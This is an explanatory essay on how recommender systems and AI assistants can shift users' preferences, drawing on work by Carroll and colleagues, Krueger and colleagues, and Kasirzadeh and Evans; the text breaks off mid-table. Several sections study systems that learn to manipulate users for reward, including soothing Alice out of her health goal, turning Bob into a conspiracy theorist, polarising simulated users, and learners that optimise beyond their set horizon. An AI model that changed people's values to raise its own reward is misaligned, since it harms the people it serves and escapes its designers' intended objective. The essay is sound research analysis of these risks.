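# How Recommender Systems and AI Assistants Change Human Values, and Why Fixing an AI's Model of Initial Values Does Not Prevent It

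## Preferences, recommender systems and value drift

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a person sees, and AI assistants answer questions and carry out tasks on request. Both adjust to what people appear to want, and what people see and hear in turn changes what they want. Most work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would wish, leaves out this second effect. It treats a person's preferences as fixed and has the system find and then serve them.

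*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. Which request should the assistant serve?

Alice presumably gave the instruction because she expected to be tempted, which is a reason for the assistant to keep following it. An assistant that drops the instruction the first time she is tempted can't help her resist. But Alice is also an adult who remembers what she asked for, and she is entitled to change her mind about her own dinner.

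Carroll and colleagues then make the example harder. Suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, she goes back to eating badly, and she is sincerely content. At the start, Alice might have found this horrifying and called it manipulation, but by the end she endorses it. In the simple version, the assistant had to choose between two wishes, whereas here it helped to produce one of them.

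### Wants, preferences, values and beliefs

What the assistant should do depends partly on what has changed in Alice, which it cannot tell from her order. She may just be hungry, she may have come to like burgers, or she may care less about her health than she did. Or she may care about her health as much as ever but, after good news from her doctor, no longer think that a burger endangers it.

Hunger is a momentary want. A taste for burgers is a stable preference, a ranking of alternatives that persists across occasions. Health is a value, a general standard that applies to many choices. The doctor's news changes a belief. Beliefs represent how the world is, while wants, preferences and values concern how it ought to be. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call beliefs "cognitive" states of mind and the other three "conative".

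The conative states also change at different speeds. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) sort them into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and collect the psychological evidence on each. Hunger and arousal alter how impatient people are and how they judge risks. Personality traits shift over the course of adulthood. Values differ between generations, and large cross-national surveys link these differences to economic security. People also keep a goal while changing how they pursue it, so their behaviour can change a lot even when what they care about stays the same.

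Carroll and colleagues use a single symbol, θ, for everything that affects how a person evaluates outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call θ the cognitive state, though "preference state" is a plainer name, and θ₀ is the state at the start. Because θ covers so much, Alice's θ changes when she gets hungry and when her doctor calls. Proving that a system changes θ therefore does not prove that it changes anyone's values.

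A recommender records clicks, viewing times and purchases rather than any of these states. Its designers infer preferences from this behavior, which economists call "revealed preference". The inference is unreliable. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan describes a user who engages with the first, third and sixth of ten posts. She may have preferred those posts, or she may have paid more attention near the top of the screen. Much of the recorded behavior is also automatic. A viewer may swipe past a medical expert who recommends a flu shot, because the expert does not look like one, and then dwell on an angry video and regret it later.

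*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) simulates videos that each have five features related to the viewer's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that act on the viewer's irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. Both sets affect whether the viewer watches to the end, but the viewer benefits only from the first. A rise in completed views could therefore come from better stories or more cliff-hangers. More data of the same kind will not necessarily show which. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation cannot separate what a person prefers from how rational the person is without normative assumptions.

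Asking people for their preferences instead also has problems. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cites a 2012 experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the preferences that participants had just recorded. Participants often changed their views to match the false record, which suggests that people construct some of their stated preferences on the spot.

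So when Alice's clicks change, a change in her values is only one possible explanation, and usually not the most likely. But behaviour can also change preferences. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Even if Alice had little preference when she clicked, the click may give her a small one.

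Value drift is a lasting change in what a person wants or holds important, whatever its cause and whether it is good or bad. The definition needs to be neutral because much drift is unobjectionable, and societies cause some of it on purpose. Kanwal and Tran give the examples of moral education, which has aimed to shape desire since Aristotle, and public health efforts against smoking. Propaganda and addiction also cause drift. Whether a particular change was legitimate is a separate ethical question. Influence is narrower than drift. A system influences a person's preferences when those preferences develop differently with the system than they would have without it.

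### How a recommender works

A large platform has too many items to assess each one while a person waits, so a quick first step, called candidate generation, cuts them to a few hundred. A slower model then predicts engagement, meaning how likely the person is to click, like, comment on, share or keep watching each candidate. Narayanan explains that the system bases this prediction on what people with similar records did when they saw similar posts. The philosophy paper *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls such reasoning actuarial, and it resembles how an insurer prices a driver's policy using the accident records of similar drivers.

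The system next multiplies each predicted probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total. A final pass adjusts the order, for instance to keep one author from filling the screen. The platform records whether the user reacts or scrolls on, and engineers train the model further on these records.

The weights strongly affect which posts spread. In 2018 Facebook adopted a formula that counted a reshare thirty times as much as a like. Content that provoked outrage gained reach, and in 2020 the company cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Narayanan, who pieced this together from leaked documents, thinks the correction may have backfired too, because the weight on comments stayed high and divisive posts attract comments.

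*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), by LinkedIn engineers Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, describes the company's feed for 1.2 billion members. Its ranking model predicts, among other things, whether a member will linger on a post beyond a set time and whether she will like, comment on or share it. The company updates its ranking models daily with new interactions. A newer model reads up to 1,000 of the posts most recently shown to a member and how she responded to each. In randomised comparisons with its predecessor, it raised time spent by 2.10 per cent and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 per cent. These are the feed's key metrics, and neither can detect a change in what members value. The code that X released in January 2026 also ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*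 (2026).

Platforms rely on engagement partly because it is easy to measure. They care about revenue and whether users come back, but nobody can trace how a single post affects either, whereas platforms can record clicks and views immediately for every item. Developers know that these are proxies and sometimes replace them with better ones. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails had become common. A click also does not show whether the viewer was satisfied afterwards, so *MTRec* (2025) adds an estimate of satisfaction to a short-video recommender trained on clicks. Average viewing time rose by about 7 per cent. Viewing time is itself a measure of engagement, so this result shows that modelling satisfaction can increase engagement, but not whether viewers were better off.

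No part of this system represents a user's values, and designers put very little knowledge of psychology into it. The algorithm finds rough patterns in behaviour. By Narayanan's figures, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The process does contain a feedback loop, though, because each new model is trained on users' reactions to posts that the previous model selected.

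### Reinforcement learning

A ranker that sorts posts by predicted engagement looks one step ahead. Reinforcement learning can look further. In this method of training, a system takes actions, receives a number after each one, and learns which actions bring high numbers over time. The number is the reward. The policy is the rule that the system follows in choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total of

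R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the action, and R gives the reward for that action and its result. H is the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps that the system counts when it chooses an action. Designers can also make later steps count for less. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a recommender that shrinks the value of engagement by a factor γ, smaller than one, with each step. If γ is one half, a minute of viewing three steps from now is worth an eighth of a minute now.

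A recommender that optimizes only for the next step should show the video the viewer is most likely to watch immediately, while one that optimizes over several weeks may do better to show the dull first episode of a series that she will then watch to the end. Carroll and colleagues observe that in reinforcement-learning recommenders, the reward at each step is generally just the engagement at that step. *RecoMind* (2025) reports significant gains in engagement from a reinforcement-learning policy deployed on a video streaming platform. The same paper calls the move from ordinary prediction to reinforcement learning costly and risky for an established platform, so it would be a mistake to assume that every feed works this way.

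Developers of AI assistants have no clicks to train on, so they collect people's judgements of answers and use them to train a reward model, a program that predicts how people would score an answer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

The formula above assumes fixed preferences because it contains a single R. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each preference state. The same burger order, with the same result, might score −1 under Alice's initial preferences and +1 under those she has a year later. The mathematics doesn't determine which θ to use, and neither did the example of the two requests, so someone has to choose.

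### Nudges and hypernudges

People were arranging the settings in which others make choices long before machine learning. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a "nudge" as any aspect of such a setting that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. A nudge must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level counts as a nudge, but banning junk food does not, because a ban forbids an option.

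Franklin and colleagues doubt that a nudge can help people towards their existing goals without also changing those goals, because behaviour forms preferences as well as expressing them. If placing fruit at eye level gets a child to eat apples every day for a year, the child may well end up liking apples. This challenges part of the usual defence of nudges, which is that they leave people's goals alone.

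The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for nudging that software personalises with large amounts of data and keeps adjusting. A canteen manager arranges one shelf for everybody, while a feed arranges a separate shelf for each visitor and rearranges it in response to what the visitor does, to raise the operator's chosen measure. That measure may not be the visitor's good. Thaler uses "sludge" for techniques that serve the designer's interest against the chooser's, and a feed tuned for viewing time could be either nudge or sludge depending on the viewer. The condition that a nudge must be easy to avoid also becomes hard to apply. A user can dismiss any single video with a swipe, but the swipe is itself data for choosing the next video, and a long sequence of suggestions may be difficult to escape even though each one is easy to refuse. Feeds are also harder for outsiders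 to scrutinise, since anyone can look at the canteen shelf but only the user sees the user's feed.

### Russell's hypothesis

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the paper with the Alice example, has made the best-known claim about where such optimisation leads. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that an algorithm designed to maximise click-through changes what users like instead of learning what they like and showing them more of it: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." The platform can then show users items they are likely to click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this sense, so the algorithm, on his account, learns to move people towards the extremes, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the argument in his BBC Reith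 Lectures, which the New Statesman (2021) reviewed.

This hypothesis combines three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that recommendations change what people want, not only what they click. The second is that these changes make people more predictable or more extreme. The third and boldest is that the algorithm learns to cause the changes because they help it meet its objective. This last claim requires an influence incentive, which means that every policy that is optimal for the system's objective must influence the user's preferences. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes a 2019 remark by Russell which suggests that he has reinforcement learning in mind. By contrast, a ranker that only sorts posts by the chance of an immediate click gives no credit for making the user more likely to click next month.

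Predictability alone would not help a platform much either, since a user who reliably clicks on nothing is perfectly predictable. The argument works only if users predictably click. *Incentives for Responsiveness* gives a possible example in emotional users, whose clicks may be easier to predict and who may therefore click more often. The same reasoning applies to watch time, so it matters less that YouTube gave up click-through in 2012.

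A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that present ones do. The contributor argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in noise and much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like. Introducing a viewer to a new channel makes her later clicks easier to predict, but it gives her information and need not change her preferences. A commenter replied that Facebook had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, which suggests at least some planning ahead.

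Users might also become more predictable without any system having learned to make them so. Ashton and Franklin describe how recommenders promote popular items, which makes those items more popular still, while people grow to like what they see often. The selection narrows and users become more alike. Platforms profit from this even if nobody intended it.

Ashton and Franklin also identify the main obstacle to testing any of these claims. After a person has used an adaptive system, an observer cannot tell whether it serves her preferences well or has changed them to be easier to serve, because engagement rises in both cases. A test therefore has to compare otherwise similar people with different feeds, and measure what they think and want by some means other than their clicks.

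## How a system changes what its users want

A recommender can change what a person wants in two ways. The change may be a side effect of posts that the recommender would also have picked if her wants were fixed. Or the recommender's objective may reward the change, so that the best-scoring posts differ from the ones it would pick if her wants were fixed. Russell's hypothesis is about rewarded change. Side effects require weaker assumptions, and even a ranker that looks only one step ahead can cause them.

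### Change as a side effect

Imagine a user whose interest is 0.55 in topic A and 0.45 in topic B. These numbers and the rule that follows are an illustration, not measurements. Each recommendation moves her interest in the topic shown 5 per cent of the way to 1 and cuts her interest in the other topic by 5 per cent. If x is her interest in the topic on the screen, then

new x = x + 0.05(1 − x)

and her interest in the other topic falls from 1 − x to 0.95(1 − x). One video about A takes her from 0.55 to 0.5725.

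If the system always recommends her current favourite, it recommends A every time. After 20 recommendations, her interest in B has fallen to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of what it was, leaving her interest at about 0.84 for A and 0.16 for B. The system has turned a slight preference into a strong one just by picking the option she was more likely to click.

If her interest equals her chance of clicking, her click rate has risen from 55 to 84 per cent. A feed that alternated between the topics, starting with A, would also change her interest, lowering it to about 0.51 after 20 steps. Without any feed, it would have stayed at 0.55.

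The example depends on the assumption that people come to like what they see. *A framework for understanding preference amplification in recommender systems* (2021), a paper from Facebook, uses a mild version of this assumption, in which users grow slightly fonder of recommendations that match their tastes and slightly less fond of the rest. In its model, every item has a score for each user, and the system picks items at random but favours those with high scores. A parameter β controls how strongly it favours them.

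The researchers then found that, without intervention, even mild drift has no fixed point, meaning a state in which further recommendations leave the user's preferences unchanged. The chance that the user likes an item rises towards one if the item's score is positive and falls towards zero otherwise. They call this preference amplification. In simulations with synthetic and real data, it was stronger when β was high, because the system then showed almost only the top-scoring items. Even when only a small share of the catalogue was problematic, a user with some initial affinity for that content received more and more of it.

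Facebook also ran an experiment on a large video platform in which it lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for users who had consistently seen a lot of them. These users then saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. If heavy exposure had been good for engagement, reducing it should have lowered engagement. The result therefore fits better with a side effect than with a change the system was rewarded for producing. But the experiment covered only one kind of video, and a rise in engagement does not show what the users had come to want.

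Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out what follows from a similar assumption. They represent a person's tastes, p, and each item, q, as arrows of length one in a space whose dimensions might be genres or themes. Her affinity for an item is the inner product p·q. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. After she consumes item q_t, her tastes become

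p_{t+1} ∝ p_t + η (p_t · q_t) q_t

where η sets how impressionable she is, and ∝ stands for rescaling the result to length one. If she likes the item, her tastes move towards it, and they move further the more she likes it. If she dislikes it, they move away. Dean and Morgenstern call this pattern biased assimilation.

Suppose the system recommends the same item every time. Their proof gives her affinity a_t after t recommendations:

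1/a_t² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a_0² − 1)

With η at 0.1 and an initial affinity of 0.5, the formula gives 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.97 after twenty. A user who starts at −0.5 reaches −0.97 after twenty, which means she strongly dislikes the item.

High ratings are therefore very easy to get. The system only has to find one item that the user likes a little and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern measure the shortfall with "regret", the sum over all steps of the gap between a perfect rating and the actual one. Under this policy, total regret stays below a fixed bound however long the process runs. In a conference poster, they extend the result to noisy ratings. The system shows one item for a while and adds up the ratings. If the sum is positive, it keeps showing that item. If not, it switches to the opposite item, provided the catalogue has one. The system has almost no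 information about the user, yet her ratings end up close to perfect, so high ratings are weak evidence that a recommender has found what suits her.

People's tastes can move apart without personalisation. Dean and Morgenstern build on a 2019 model by Hązła and colleagues in which everyone sees the same content, yet biased assimilation splits the population into two groups with opposite tastes. With personalised recommendations, people's tastes can instead concentrate on a few parts of the catalogue.

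However, Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users quickly tire of highly similar recommendations, which would lower their interest in a familiar topic. If that effect dominated, the user in the toy example would lose some interest in A each time she saw it, and a system that recommended her current favourite would end up switching between the topics. The models assume that liking reinforces itself, so they cannot show how often it does.

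### Keeping preferences where they were

Dean and Morgenstern also consider the goal of keeping the person's tastes close to where they started. They replace the rating with the score p_t · p_0, which is highest when her present tastes match her initial ones. Recommending an item that exactly matched her initial tastes would achieve this, but the catalogue may not contain one.

Their solution is to choose items at random, in proportions that make their effects on the user's tastes cancel out on average. Suppose her tastes lie midway between two kinds of film she likes. Showing her only one kind pulls her tastes towards it. Showing each kind half the time pulls them equally in both directions, so on average they don't move. Mathematically, p_0 has to be the dominant eigenvector of the average of qqᵀ over the recommended items. The average recommendation then strengthens tastes in the direction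 of p_0 the most, without turning them.

The result requires the system to know or estimate her initial tastes. Estimating them is difficult because every recommendation that reveals her tastes also shifts them. The catalogue must also be varied enough to shift her tastes in the directions needed, and her sensitivity, η, must shrink over time roughly as 1/(1 + t). The total deviation from her initial tastes then grows only with the logarithm of the number of recommendations, so the average deviation per step tends to zero.

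In the toy example, suppose the system shows topic A with probability p, the user's current interest in A. Her interest then rises by 0.05(1 − p) with probability p and falls by 0.05p with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is zero. Across many such users, the average stays at 0.55. But each user's interest still changes at random, and because her sensitivity never fades, she eventually becomes interested in almost nothing but A or almost nothing but B. If her sensitivity faded fast enough, she would settle somewhere in between.

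### When the objective rewards the change

In the original toy example, a system that planned 20 steps ahead would show A every time, just as a one-step system would, so nobody could tell from its choices whether it had accounted for the user's drift. The two systems choose differently if a click on B is worth 1.2 times as much as a click on A, perhaps because the videos about B are longer. A is still the better choice for a single step, at 0.55 against 1.2 × 0.45 = 0.54, so a one-step system always shows A.

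Over 20 steps, however, showing A every time earns about 14.2 and showing B every time earns about 15.5, because each video about B increases the user's interest in B. A system that counts all 20 steps therefore earns more by turning a user who slightly prefers A into one whose interest in B is 0.80. If her interests were fixed, showing A would earn more over any number of steps. User tampering is the term for a recommender changing a user's opinions to increase later engagement.

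Carroll and colleagues provide a general framework for such cases. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, to people whose preferences can change. It has five parts:

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations in the outside world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of preference states that the person might be in, and R_θ is the family of reward functions that replaces the single R. T is the transition function,

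T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

which gives the probability of the next situation and the next preference state, given the current ones and the system's action. An action can therefore change the person as well as her surroundings.

Real-time reward scores each step by the preference state that the person is in at that step:

R_{θ_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{θ_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

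Scoring each moment by the preferences the person has at the time seems reasonable, since she is the one living through it. A reinforcement-learning recommender in effect maximises the sum of these scores, whether or not its developers chose that goal, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. A system can increase the sum either by satisfying her present preferences better or by changing her preferences to ones that produce higher scores.

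Carroll and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with a man named Bob, whom an AI system can expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he wants it always to show them, even if he recovered. They call such a case "normatively ambiguous" because no policy is best under both of Bob's reward functions.

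The first exposure scores −100, because Bob judges it in his natural state. Each later one scores +100, because by then he judges as a believer. For the value of leaving him alone, the paper's appendix gives 10 per step in an example about an AI personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. With these payoffs, the totals are:

| Steps counted | Expose Bob at every step | Leave Bob alone |
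|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

Exposure breaks even at two steps in the sense that its own costs and gains cancel, though leaving Bob alone is still better by 20. From three steps on, real-time reward favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist. (Another part of the appendix lists the example as a case in which influence is best at every horizon, which these payoffs contradict.)

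A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, the system ought to convert Bob, since his later satisfaction outweighs his initial dislike. Carroll and colleagues answer that this argument assumes both that a person's scores can be added across time and that a score of 100 from Bob the believer means the same as a score of 100 from Bob before his conversion. Philosophers dispute both assumptions.

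One could make natural Bob's objection grow with the number of steps, so that converting him is never the best choice. Bob the believer could then raise his own scores in response, and natural Bob could raise his again, without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this escalation to strategic voting. It suggests that choosing different numbers would not fix the example's problem.

It also does not help to treat Bob's preference state as part of the situation and write a single reward function that depends on it. Under the usual reading, such a function scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, which is the same as real-time reward. Initial reward, which scores every step by Bob's initial preferences, would lead the system to leave him alone, but only because he starts in his natural state.

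Carroll and colleagues say an objective creates an influence incentive whenever every optimal policy influences the person. They deliberately made this definition broad enough to include side effects. They give the example of an objective that rewards a system only for acting at random. If random actions happen to change people's preferences, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though it does not reward the change.

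By the same standard, the simple ranker that takes the toy user to 0.84 has an influence incentive. *Incentives for Responsiveness* defines a narrower notion, an instrumental control incentive, which exists roughly when controlling the user's preferences would help the system score better. Russell claims that the algorithm learns to change people because doing so improves its score. An influence incentive in the broad sense is not enough to support that claim, which needs something like the narrower notion.

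### How far ahead the system looks

Given Bob's payoffs, a simple remedy seems to be having the system count no more than two steps. Some earlier researchers had recommended shorter horizons as protection against unwanted influence, while others had recommended longer ones. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by showing that the optimisation horizon matters in three ways.

A system trained over a longer horizon can learn more kinds of influence. If it takes ten steps to teach someone a difficult concept, or to manipulate her, a system trained over five steps cannot complete the plan during training, so it cannot learn that the plan increases its reward. A system can learn one-step influence at any horizon.

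A longer horizon also gives influence more time to pay for itself. Compared with leaving Bob alone, the first exposure costs the system 110, and each later one gains it 90. It is 20 behind after two steps and 70 ahead after three. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a class of simple cases. The person has two possible preference states and starts in one of them. A particular action moves her into the other, after which she cannot return, and chance plays no part. Their theorem compares two long-run averages of real-time reward, which can be written

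(average available after influence) − (best average available without influence) > ε

where ε is a small margin. If the inequality holds, then at every sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences her. The reason is that the cost of getting her there is finite, while the advantage accumulates at every step afterwards. Strictly speaking, Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he recovers when the system stops, but the same reasoning applies.

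The theorem applies widely because it requires only a state in which the influenced person yields somewhat more reward on average. She need not be extreme, addicted or deceived. But whether such a state exists for real users is an empirical question, and "sufficiently long" might mean a few steps or millions. The theorem is also about optimal policies, whereas a trained system finds only what its data allow. The theorem is therefore compatible with the Effective Altruism Forum contributor's suspicion that noise would swamp any gain from changing people.

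Finally, a longer horizon can help a system avoid harms that a short one leaves out, as Carroll and colleagues show with the example of clickbait. A misleading headline yields more reward than ordinary news when the user first sees it, but it leaves her disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces later reward. A system with a horizon of one shows her clickbait because it optimizes only the immediate reward, while a system with a longer horizon shows her news. The short horizon is therefore worse for both the user and the platform's long-run engagement. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test was successful.

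The harm that one-step clickbait does to her trust is a side effect under the distinction at the start of this section, because the system would show the same headline to a user who could never become disillusioned. Looking further ahead helps because the objective then penalises the loss of trust.

A system's behaviour can also depend on whether its horizon is fixed or moves forward with each step. If training treats each user's visit as an episode of fixed length, the best policy in the clickbait example is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, since nothing after that step affects the total. A system that looks the same number of steps ahead at every step never reaches a last one, so with a horizon of two or more it keeps showing news. Carroll and colleagues treat these as two interpretations of the same number H, and for some objectives they lead to different behaviour.

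No horizon length is safe in general, because the horizon acts in several ways at once. In one of the paper's worked examples, a system earns 1 per step if it leaves the user alone. If it influences her, it earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on. With a horizon of one, no influence is possible. From two to five steps, influence is possible but earns less than leaving her alone. From six to fifteen it is the best policy, and from sixteen on it again earns less, because the declining rewards have erased the gain. Another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is contrived, makes influence optimal at every odd horizon and at no even one.

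Real platforms can influence people in many ways, and each kind of influence can depend differently on how far ahead the system optimizes. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose developers extend this horizon to get rid of clickbait, which allows the system to learn to make users addicted. If they shortened the horizon again to prevent addiction, the clickbait would come back.

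### Incentives that training can reveal

Choosing a horizon also assumes that developers can make a system respect it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested this assumption in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system's outputs change its input data, including its users. In a news recommender, this may be the shift Russell describes, in which users become easier to predict.

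That can happen in two ways. Readers may grow more interested in what the site shows them, or readers who are hard to predict may leave. If a site publishes inflammatory articles and moderate readers stop visiting, its audience becomes more extreme even though nobody has changed their mind. Some auto-induced shift is useful. For example, a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions changes its own data by preventing the collisions it predicted.

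Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive exists from whether a learner responds to it. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed to a learner that, with unlimited training and capacity, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden from a learner that would not. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it has too little data or because other behaviours raise performance more. For a one-step recommender, an incentive to change its users may be present but hidden, since its training never connects a recommendation with the fact that it made users easier to serve later.

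Two small tasks, called unit tests, check which training methods keep such an incentive hidden. In one, the learner guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. It passes if it keeps guessing zero.

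The other task is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here, the agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more than cooperating at the current step but a full point less at the next. The agent's training counts only the current step, so it should always defect. If it mostly cooperates, it has learned to act for the later reward and fails the test.

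Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. With large populations, the learners often failed. Each learner still optimized only one step ahead, but the procedure compared their scores after several steps. By then, learners that had been cooperating were benefiting from their earlier moves, so the procedure copied them. The incentive to look ahead therefore came from selection among the learners.

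Some failures occurred even when the procedure compared learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because an agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, which raises its current score. They got a similar result without a population of learners, using Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action. The Q-learning agent ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only from starting conditions they had set up for the purpose. So a developer can set the horizon to one step and still get behaviour that serves later steps.

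Companies that compare versions of a recommender over weeks and keep the one with more engagement are also selecting among learners. If each version keeps the same users throughout the comparison, a version that has made its users more responsive is more likely to be kept. Krueger and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference from their result. The effect would not require reinforcement learning or any intention by the company.

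They also propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment. A learner that makes its environment easier then passes the benefit to the next learner and gains no advantage over its rivals. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level under ordinary training. The exceptions were small populations with very frequent comparisons, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

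The experimenters then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Whenever the system puts an article at the top, the user's interest in that type of article rises a little. Users also return more often when the top article interests them more. The experiment tested whether population-based training makes the change in users' interests larger. It could not test whether recommendations change people, because both effects were built into the simulation.

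The experiment used 20 learners and 20 trials, each run with and without population-based training from the same random starting point. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and increased the total change in interests. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user.

A system that learns better may simply have more effect, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training produced more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and less when it was below. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. If so, tests on weak systems would give false reassurance, but the 60 per cent threshold comes from a simulation and cannot be applied to a real platform.

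They also call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality". They base its rule about rising interest on the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a claim as more accurate if they have seen it before. This effect is evidence of a change in belief, but the simulation's rule also assumes that believing a story makes people want more like it.

Context swapping did not work on the simulated news site. With population-based training, the drift stayed about as large as before, and without it, the main effect of swapping was to hinder learning. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the method is unsuitable here because users of different copies of the site come to like different articles, so a learner that moves between copies makes wrong predictions. Real groups of users also differ from one another, which makes this failure more relevant to actual platforms than the success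 in the unit tests.

Even a perfect method of this kind would not prevent side effects. Krueger and colleagues point out that a behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive for it is hidden. They often prefer a system with no incentive to change people's preferences to one with an incentive to preserve them, because the latter would be rewarded for stopping people from changing their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. But a system with no incentive to change preferences can still change them, as the ordinary learners on the simulated news site did with every article they recommended.

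## Polarisation by content recommenders

The clearest demonstration that a recommender can learn to polarise its users is a computer simulation in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023). Kasirzadeh and Evans first describe how a system rewarded for engagement could earn more reward by changing people's opinions. They then train a system on simulated users to see whether it does this.

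### From recommendation to opinion to click

Their map is a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has one kind of node for the system's decisions, another for the things those decisions may affect, and a third for rewards. A_t is the post that the system recommends at step t. S_{t+1} is the updated record of what it has recommended and what the user has clicked on, and R_t is the resulting reward. The route that designers want the system to use is

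A_t → S_{t+1} → R_t

The system recommends a post, the user clicks on it, and the click earns a reward.

The record leaves out part of what determines the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have just joined a platform and have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a further variable for the interests and opinions that the record doesn't show, which plays the role of the preference state θ. Since reading can change a person's interests, an arrow runs from each recommendation to the user's next preference state, and this opens a second route:

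A_t → θ_{t+1} → S_{t+2} → R_{t+1}

Here the recommendation changes the user's opinions, her new opinions affect whether she clicks on the next post, and that click earns a later reward. The reward function stays the same throughout, so a click is always worth the same amount, but how likely she is to click changes.

The second route gives the system an instrumental control incentive over her opinions, but the diagram cannot show whether changing them would increase its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system has this incentive and can raise its expected reward by influencing her. A system "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect preferences.

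This definition covers changes that a recommender is rewarded for causing, but not side effects, such as when a one-step ranker entrenches a user's taste by always showing their current favourite.

### A recommender that learns to polarise

In the simulation, the system recommends 30 political posts to a user, one after another. Each comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The system earns one point per click, and it can see only how many posts from each source it has shown and how many of them the user clicked on. The five types of user start with these probabilities of clicking:

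| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

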